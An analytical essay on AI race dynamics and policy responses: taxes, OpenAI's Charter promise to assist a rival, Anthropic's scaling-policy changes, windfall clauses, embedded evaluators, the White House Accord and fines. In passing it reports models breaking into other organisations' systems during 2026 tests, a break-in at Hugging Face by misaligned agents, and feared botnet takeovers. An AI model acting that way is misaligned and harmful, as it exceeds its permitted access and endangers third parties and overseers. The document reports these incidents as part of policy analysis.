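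They assume that society learns about the dangers at the same rate however widely people use the technology. They acknowledge that if early use reveals the dangers, some experiments would be worth the risk. Their tax applies to firms that use AI, so it would do nothing to prevent a disaster during training.

### A tax that leaves the prize in place

Even a correctly calculated tax may do little to slow a race. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $50 billion to whichever arrives first, and skipping some tests adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of the $100 trillion disaster. The tax for skipping them is therefore $1 billion. If both companies test, each has an even chance of winning, worth $25 billion. If only one tests, it gets nothing and its rival gets $49 billion after tax. If neither tests, each expects $24 billion after tax. Each company does better by skipping the tests whatever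 its rival does, so both skip them and pay the tax, and neither gains an advantage.

The tax would have to exceed $25 billion, 25 times the expected harm, to change their decision. To set it, the legislator would need to know what winning is worth as well as how dangerous the model is. At an added risk of 1 in 1,000, a tax equal to the expected harm would be $100 billion, easily enough to make both companies test. The problem is therefore worst for risks that look small. Counting the hazard was not enough to stop the race in Gan's model either.

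Taxing profits would reduce what a company gains from winning the race, but it would also reduce, by the same proportion, what the company stands to lose in a disaster, so the company would have no more reason to slow down.

### Relocation and political capture

Developers might move abroad to avoid a tax, or fall behind rivals that do not pay it. A tax on every model sold in a country, wherever it was trained, would stop companies from escaping by moving their data centres, but like Europe's product directive, it would not reach developers that sell nothing there. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. On this view, limits on American developers' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. A very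 high tax might shrink it more, and a government that feared this would set the rate below the expected harm.

Companies may also use their political influence to weaken a tax or win exemptions. Many American states already subsidise compute through tax exemptions for data centres. According to TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’*, Ohio expected its exemptions to cost $136 million in 2026, but they cost $1.6 billion. Virginia and Georgia have each lost almost $2 billion. If θ is high, these subsidies make an AI race less safe. But Ohio's governor stopped taking applications for the exemptions after the cost became public, which suggests that voters can sometimes overcome the industry's influence.

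Caps can also favour powerful companies. In New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), smaller developers complain that an industry-wide freeze would preserve the leaders' advantage. A tax that rose with the added risk would fall mainly on the leaders, but a flat fee of several billion dollars would keep small companies out.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows how much damage to expect, so any tax would be arbitrary. But having no tax sets the rate at zero, which is correct only if the added risk is zero. The uncertainty is a better argument for a cap than for doing nothing, at least where harm might rise steeply as the risky activity increases.

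### What governments had proposed by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted or formally proposed a tax aimed at catastrophic AI risk. Faivre and Cen describe a Virginia tax on data centres' electricity use as apparently the first of its kind in the United States, but it addresses their local effects. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Senator Warren has called for a tax on data centres that rises with their energy use, to offset household bills and share AI's gains.

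Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger tax. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), companies covered by his bill would give half their stock to a public fund, which would make yearly payments to everyone in the country. The main purpose is to share the wealth, but the government would also get seats on the companies' boards and could use them to argue for caution.

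The American bills that address catastrophe rely on limits and orders. One would cap compute by pausing work on every system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new government department had issued safety rules. Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* describes and opposes the bill, which had not had a hearing or a vote by November. The closest proposal to a corrective tax may be one in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, which suggests giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold.

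A tax would have a practical advantage in the United States because Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The president can still veto a tax. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects it to be hard to find the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override President Trump on AI.

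## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

A company can promise to leave a race without waiting for Congress to act. OpenAI made such a promise in its Charter, a short statement of principles first published in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory with no shareholders.

In the Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". By AGI it meant "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

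People often call this promise merge-and-assist, and the blogger caput, in *Their principles*, calls it "the merge clause", but the Charter does not use the word "merge". OpenAI could close its own project and lend the rival its engineers and computers without the two companies merging. The promise is also separate from a clause in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once somebody achieved AGI. That clause appears to have ended in April 2026.

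### Fewer teams and less enmity

If OpenAI stopped competing, the race would have one fewer team, which usually makes it safer. In the 2013 model, the benefit depends on which team leaves. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, all three know these figures, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The leader can then set its safety level only as high as its lead, 0.1, so the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. If the second developer leaves, the lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. If the third leaves, nothing changes. OpenAI's promise would therefore do the most good if OpenAI were a close second, but that is when it would be most tempted to keep racing.

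The promise to assist concerns enmity. OpenAI wrote that it would "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to build safe and beneficial AGI, so by that statement it would lose almost nothing if a careful rival succeeded. In the example, if the second developer's enmity fell from 1 to 0.25, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.4 even if nobody left the race. Any help that made the leader more capable would also widen its lead over the third developer.

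### Who would judge the rival?

OpenAI named no outside judge in the Charter and didn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", so it would decide for itself whether a rival was either. It would have a reason to decide against the rival, since it could then keep competing. Its doubts might also be sincere, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, and either company could cite this as grounds for distrusting the other.

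Measuring how close a rival is to AGI would be just as hard. OpenAI can test the models a competitor sells but not the ones the competitor hasn't released. Outside evaluators might help. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. But the evaluators could compare the two companies only if both allowed it.

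The example trigger is also ambiguous. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within two years, and OpenAI and two rivals are equally likely to build it first. If "success" means being first, each rival has only a one-in-three chance, so neither meets the trigger even though the race is evenly matched. If it means building AGI within two years, whether or not first, both rivals meet it. OpenAI would still have to decide whether either was ahead of it, because the promise covers only a project that gets close "before we do". A company that raises money by telling investors it is in the lead would find it hard to announce that a rival is about to win. If two companies claimed to lead, each could wait for the other to stop.

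OpenAI also gave no rule for choosing between two rivals that both qualified. Helping the leader would widen its lead. Helping a more careful rival that was behind might push the leader to cut corners, as Jensen and colleagues found with subsidies. Helping both would leave them racing each other, unless OpenAI required them to work together as a condition of its help.

### What assistance could mean

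OpenAI has not explained what its assistance would consist of. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) describes the clause as being about helping other organisations "to advance safety" instead of racing with them. This is narrower than the Charter's promise to assist the project itself. On the narrower reading, OpenAI might share methods for controlling AI but keep its computers and its best models to itself.

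OpenAI has already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety without having stopped competing with them. In September 2026, it was reportedly negotiating a legally binding agreement with Anthropic to test each other's commercial models. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, neither company would keep the data it obtained. Such tests could reveal flaws, but the companies would still be racing each other.

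Antitrust law may limit more ambitious help. The main American rule against restraints of trade applies to agreements between companies, so OpenAI could lawfully close its project on its own. But the Charter provides for agreements. Lawyers have warned that coordination among the leading developers might count as restricting output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). A safety motive might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

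Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to consider an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks companies don't need one, and Altman has said they don't have to wait for one before acting. But Altman was talking about slowing development and stressed that he did not mean stopping it, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. His view is therefore weak evidence that two of the largest developers could lawfully agree that one would leave the market. A full merger would be harder still, since antitrust agencies review large mergers and tend to be wary when the companies are close competitors.

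### From the Charter to the restructuring

The promise had more legal support in its early years than it has now. OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. The company's operating agreement, quoted by Lawfare, put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", so investors who lost money because OpenAI stepped aside would have had difficulty claiming they hadn't been warned.

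In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman. Reuters and The Information reported that the board had then approached Amodei about replacing him and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Amodei had declined. The board was looking for a new chief executive during a crisis, not invoking the clause, and nothing in the reports suggested that it had judged Anthropic to be close to AGI. Down To Earth's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* recounts that Altman was back within five days after pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees. A board that tried to keep the Charter's promise would probably face the same pressure.

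In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider the public as well as its shareholders. The proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control and did not mention the Charter. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, campaigners asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. OpenAI (2025) told its critics that it was complying fully with the law.

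The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025 on several conditions, one of which concerned the Charter. The two states describe this condition differently. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company only has to "publish" the Charter, which the memorandum describes as containing the principles the company will use. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop competing and assist a rival, but conceded that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company, and it isn't.

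### Two sets of principles

By March 2026, at least one critic was arguing that the promise's condition had been met and that OpenAI should give up the race. That argument requires showing that AGI is more likely than not within two years, that a rival is closer to it than OpenAI, and that the rival is careful enough to deserve help. Forecasts and comparisons of released models give some evidence for the first two, though a model that scores slightly higher on today's tests may not be closer to AGI. Whether a rival is careful enough is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI has kept that decision for itself.

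In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles that left the promise out. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The closest replacement is an expectation that OpenAI may work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That would be a joint pause, after which OpenAI could resume competing. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also describes a shift away from the long-term risks of AGI towards AI's present effects on society.

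But OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on its website in August 2026 with the clause intact. The company therefore has two sets of principles. In June OpenAI (2026) said that the new ones guide its work, but its agreements with the attorneys general refer to the old ones. Leaving the promise out of the new document does not cancel it, but it suggests that the company's leaders no longer consider it central.

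### Where the promise stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have withdrawn the promise or acted on it, and no court has decided whether it is binding. In May a jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of direction because he had sued too late, so the jury never decided whether the company had strayed from its mission.

California could try to enforce the memorandum in a San Francisco court, but a rival hoping for assistance is not a party to it. Neither California nor OpenAI can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The state might argue that OpenAI breaks its promise if it publishes principles it doesn't intend to follow. OpenAI could answer that it promised only to publish them. OpenAI might also be able to rewrite the Charter, because amending it is not among the changes that the memorandum says require 21 days' notice to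 the attorney general.

A different condition may matter more because it requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The directors would have to ignore investors' losses if stepping aside for a safer rival is a safety issue, but could weigh those losses against the public interest if it is a business decision. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security".

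California has at least shown that it is willing to sue OpenAI. In November it accused the company of endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The newspaper describes the case as being about the break-in at Hugging Face, not the Charter.

### Could a company with investors keep it?

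OpenAI has much more to lose than it did in 2018. In November 2026 it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. If stepping aside wiped out half of that value, investors would lose $625 billion. OpenAI also made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so the new money would cover about three months of losses at that rate. Investors would be unlikely to fund further losses at a company that had stopped competing, and OpenAI might soon have little left to assist a rival with. The rival could compensate investors with its own shares, giving them a stake in its success, but the deal would then look much more like a merger to an antitrust agency.

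The people deciding would have divided loyalties. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). Other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The Foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company after the restructuring and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed.

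Some evidence suggests that the Foundation can resist commercial pressure. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to a model and had met no resistance. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. But giving up the race would be a much larger sacrifice than delaying a model or a share sale.

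### An empty promise or a public standard?

A sceptic would say that OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the promise in 2018 and has more to lose by keeping it as the time to do so approaches. OpenAI decides who judges whether the promise applies, by what test, and when, and it faces no fixed penalty for doing nothing. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise like this should not change what any of them does.

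The promise has still been useful to people outside the company. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", and campaigners can hold OpenAI to a standard that it wrote itself. A director who wanted OpenAI to stop competing could point out that the company had publicly contemplated doing so since 2018. If the race is closer to an assurance game, a careful rival that believed the promise would have less reason to cut its own precautions for fear of being overtaken.

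The sceptic is probably right about what OpenAI would do if left to itself. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) argues that outsiders can hardly judge the character of an AI company's directors, so the company should create ways to put outside pressure on them. For this promise, OpenAI could let independent evaluators judge how close each rival is to building AGI and how careful it is, and could agree in advance what help it would give. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on its mission and to describe how it is preparing to keep it. The report was due around the end of October, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December.

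## Other voluntary promises not to race

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival would take effect only near the end of a race. AI companies have made other promises that could restrain them earlier. Some commit a company to hold back regardless of what its rivals do, and others only if its rivals hold back too. A company can also try to lead by example, or agree in advance to give away part of what it wins.

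### A promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not meet its safety requirements in time. The promise was close to unconditional, but a footnote added in October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival built equally dangerous models without those safeguards.

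In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the third of its safety levels, which included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says the cost was reasonable. In February 2026 it removed the promise to pause from its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to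 avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

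The argument about competition assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than those that continue. In Gan's model, where the developers are equally careful, one developer's restraint still lowers the risk. Anthropic may be right that it is more careful than its rivals, but any developer could believe the same of itself. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

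TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and its board could approve changes. But the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One person replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

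### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without them. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had said that its adoption of the safeguards in its own policy might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

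Anthropic's version 3.0 contains three promises of this kind. In them, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
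| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Conditional promises can sustain cooperation because they make cheating less profitable. In an earlier example, two careful developers got 3 each, two careless ones got 1 each, and a careless developer facing a careful one got 4. Suppose two developers receive these payoffs every year, and each promises to stay careful only as long as the other does. A developer that cheats gets 4 in the first year and 1 a year after that, instead of 3 every year. By the end of the second year, it has 5 instead of 6. The promise doesn't deter cheating if the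 rival wouldn't notice it, or if the race would end before the rival could respond.

The same promises can also spread one company's carelessness to all the others. Suppose four developers have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a fifth, which has promised nothing, has safeguards rated 3. If each of the four may relax its safeguards to just above the level of its least careful rival, all of them can end up near 3. The threat of retaliation does not deter the fifth developer, which never meant to be careful, and the public is worse off because it faces five dangerous developers instead of one.

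OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises differ in what each company does when it cannot tell how careful its rivals are. Under OpenAI's clause, the safeguards stay until OpenAI confirms that the danger has changed. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of qualifying as careful, the chance that all four qualified would be only about 66 per cent.

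Neither promise to delay applies in a close race if even one competitor is careless or secretive. Close races are among the most dangerous in the 2013 model. The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead resembles the leader's strategy in that model, which is to take only the precautions its lead allows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

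### The race to the top

Anthropic also hoped that its example would lead its rivals to compete to be safer, which it calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

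If this works, it makes carelessness less profitable, as customers did in the earlier example. But recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, such as a published policy, and they can't easily see a decision to monitor fewer training runs.

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own. OpenAI's policy came out three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's came out about eight months after. Anthropic also says that some companies introduced filters similar to its own to block help with biological weapons, and that these policies influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk.

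This is evidence that companies copy one another's safety practices, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic's example mattered. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The practices that lasted also required fairly little of companies. OpenAI's first policy, in December 2023, did contain a potentially demanding promise to develop a model further only if its risk, after safeguards, was rated "high" or lower, with no exception for what competitors did. But OpenAI gave itself such an exception in April 2025, and Anthropic removed its own promise to pause in February 2026.

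Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even the best current safety practice is badly inadequate. Whether the safety gains justify the faster race depends on how much of the danger the copied practices remove. Filters against weapons requests probably prevent some misuse, but they do little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

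### Giving away part of the prize

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by developers to donate a large share of any extremely high profits from AI to good causes. The clause was meant to spread the benefits of AI, but it could also make a race less dangerous by narrowing the gap between how the winner and the losers would fare.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a clause to the 2013 race model. If the winner donates a share *t* of the prize, enmity falls from *e* to

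*e* × (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*).

Here *d* measures how much less the developers value donated money than money the winner keeps. It is 0 if they value both equally and 1 if they place no value on the donations. The clause has no effect on safety when *d* is 1, because it then makes winning and losing less attractive in the same proportion.

Suppose two developers with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1 each promise to donate 60 per cent of the prize. They value a donated dollar two-thirds as much as a dollar kept, so *d* is one-third. The fraction is then 0.4/0.8, so enmity falls to 0.5. If both developers know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 67 to 42 per cent. If neither knows anyone's capability, it falls from 50 per cent to zero.

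The developers gain as well. When they know each other's capabilities, each one's average payoff rises from about 0.17 to 0.35, even after the donation, because a disaster is less likely to destroy the prize. Once they learn who is ahead, the leader would still prefer to keep the clause unless its lead exceeded 0.8, which happens in only 4 per cent of races. This agrees with Bova and colleagues' more general finding that developers seldom want to withdraw after learning one another's strength.

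A developer could refuse to sign and still benefit from the safer race. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. Making the winner pay is harder, since a company powerful enough to earn such profits might also be able to defy a court. The prize may also include political or military power, which the winner cannot easily donate.

No frontier developer appears to have adopted a windfall clause with its rivals. OpenAI once had a similar policy of its own, which capped investors' returns, with any excess to go to its nonprofit, but it dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

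### Amodei's call to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that the whole industry improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

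He set out three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could check whether it followed its safety practices and commitments. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Admitting evaluators doesn't slow anyone down by itself, but rivals could more readily trust a promise to slow down if someone could check it.

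Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the idea, but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent accidents during training or internal use. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China saw the proposal as an attempt to hold it back.

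In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting Amodei set the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A coordinated slowdown would suit the company in the lead, and Amodei wrote that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to design the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits would be a mistake.

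At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also slowed down a little on its own. It postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capability work to safety and alignment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses. But the delay is short, and it followed a summer of incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

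Anthropic also introduced a trial waiting period of 14 days after training a new model, before its researchers may use it to develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer. The gap may partly reflect caution about an untested rule, but the race models also predict it, since a company will accept a longer delay if its rivals must wait too.

### What the evaluators can see

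On 16 November OpenAI named the four organisations that would carry out its first embedded assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as a pilot.

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
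| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators will see more than outsiders usually do, including unreleased models and some training data. Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's premises.

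This is still much less than an employee can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who know about a problem from coming forward. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

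Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to how much of the investigation OpenAI controls. Some control is reasonable, because the evaluators could otherwise leak valuable or dangerous information. More seriously, none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, as TheZvi points out. Amodei had listed that check first among the evaluators' tasks. A rival also couldn't learn from any of the four whether OpenAI was keeping a promise to slow down. TheZvi thinks Anthropic has also fallen short of giving its evaluators full employee-like access.

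### The White House Accord and earlier pledges

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its new assessments support its commitments under the Accord.

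The Accord sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI, so a signatory could pass every audit and still race as fast as its computers allow. Audits might make each system safer, but in Gan's model a safety requirement without a limit on speed left racing developers with a high risk of catastrophe.

Earlier pledges suggest that companies will keep some of their promises under the Accord and neglect others. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was slightly above half. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.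 A low score means that outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promise, since it might protect its weights well without describing how.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set out in advance. This promise of unilateral restraint is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later statement that it cannot commit alone to the safety standards it recommends for everyone. But the companies chose their own thresholds, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

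### What makes a promise credible

A promise not to race is more credible if others can see whether the company keeps it, if breaking it brings a heavy penalty, and if rivals are bound as well. Better monitoring allows a smaller penalty. Suppose a company could gain $2 billion by secretly breaking a promise. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion to deter it, but if the chance is 80 per cent, the penalty only has to exceed $2.5 billion. Binding rivals reduces what a company loses by keeping its word.

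At present the main penalty for breaking such a promise is a damaged reputation, which may not be enough to deter companies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and was widely criticised, but according to Karpf, by September it had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. Customers do not seem to have punished it much, though losing the trust of some safety researchers may have hurt it in ways that do not show up in its profits.

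A company can also arrange to face no legal penalty for breaking its most demanding promises. California now requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic meets that requirement with a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

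## Laws and treaties that bind every developer

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it thought a careful company acting alone would fall behind careless ones. A rule that binds every developer removes most of that disadvantage, because a company that slows down to comply keeps its position relative to rivals that also comply. Making sure that every rival complies is difficult.

### How large a fine has to be

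Suppose two developers each decide whether to finish safety tests before a release, and the government fines any developer it catches skipping them. The table shows one developer's payoff in billions of dollars, using invented numbers. Here *q* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the fine.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 6 | −2 |
| **Developer skips the tests** | 8 − *qF* | 2 − *qF* |

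Without a fine, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gains $2 billion by skipping the tests if its rival runs them, and $4 billion if its rival skips them too. If the expected fine, *qF*, is between $2 billion and $4 billion, a developer does better by testing only if its rival also tests. This is an assurance game, and both could still skip the tests because each expects the other to. If *qF* is above $4 billion, a developer does better by testing whatever its rival does.

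If the government catches half of all offenders, a fine just over $4 billion is enough to deter developers that trust each other, and a fine just over $8 billion is enough to deter those that don't. If it catches one in ten, the fines must be just over $20 billion and $40 billion. Fines that large may exceed what a company can pay, so a regulator that rarely catches anyone would benefit more from extra inspectors or the power to stop a release than from a higher fine.

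A fine can stop a race that a correctly calculated Pigouvian tax would not, because the fine depends on what a developer gains by cheating, while the tax depends on the harm.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model, and order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. That would not deter either developer in the example even if they were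 certain to be caught, but losing the European market would probably cost them much more.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, which has no such ban.

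A developer can comply with both laws and still train its next model as fast as its computers allow, although tests and paperwork take some time. The bill in Congress to pause the largest systems and the compulsory waiting period that Amodei wants would both limit that speed, but neither is law.

### When a joint slowdown is a cartel

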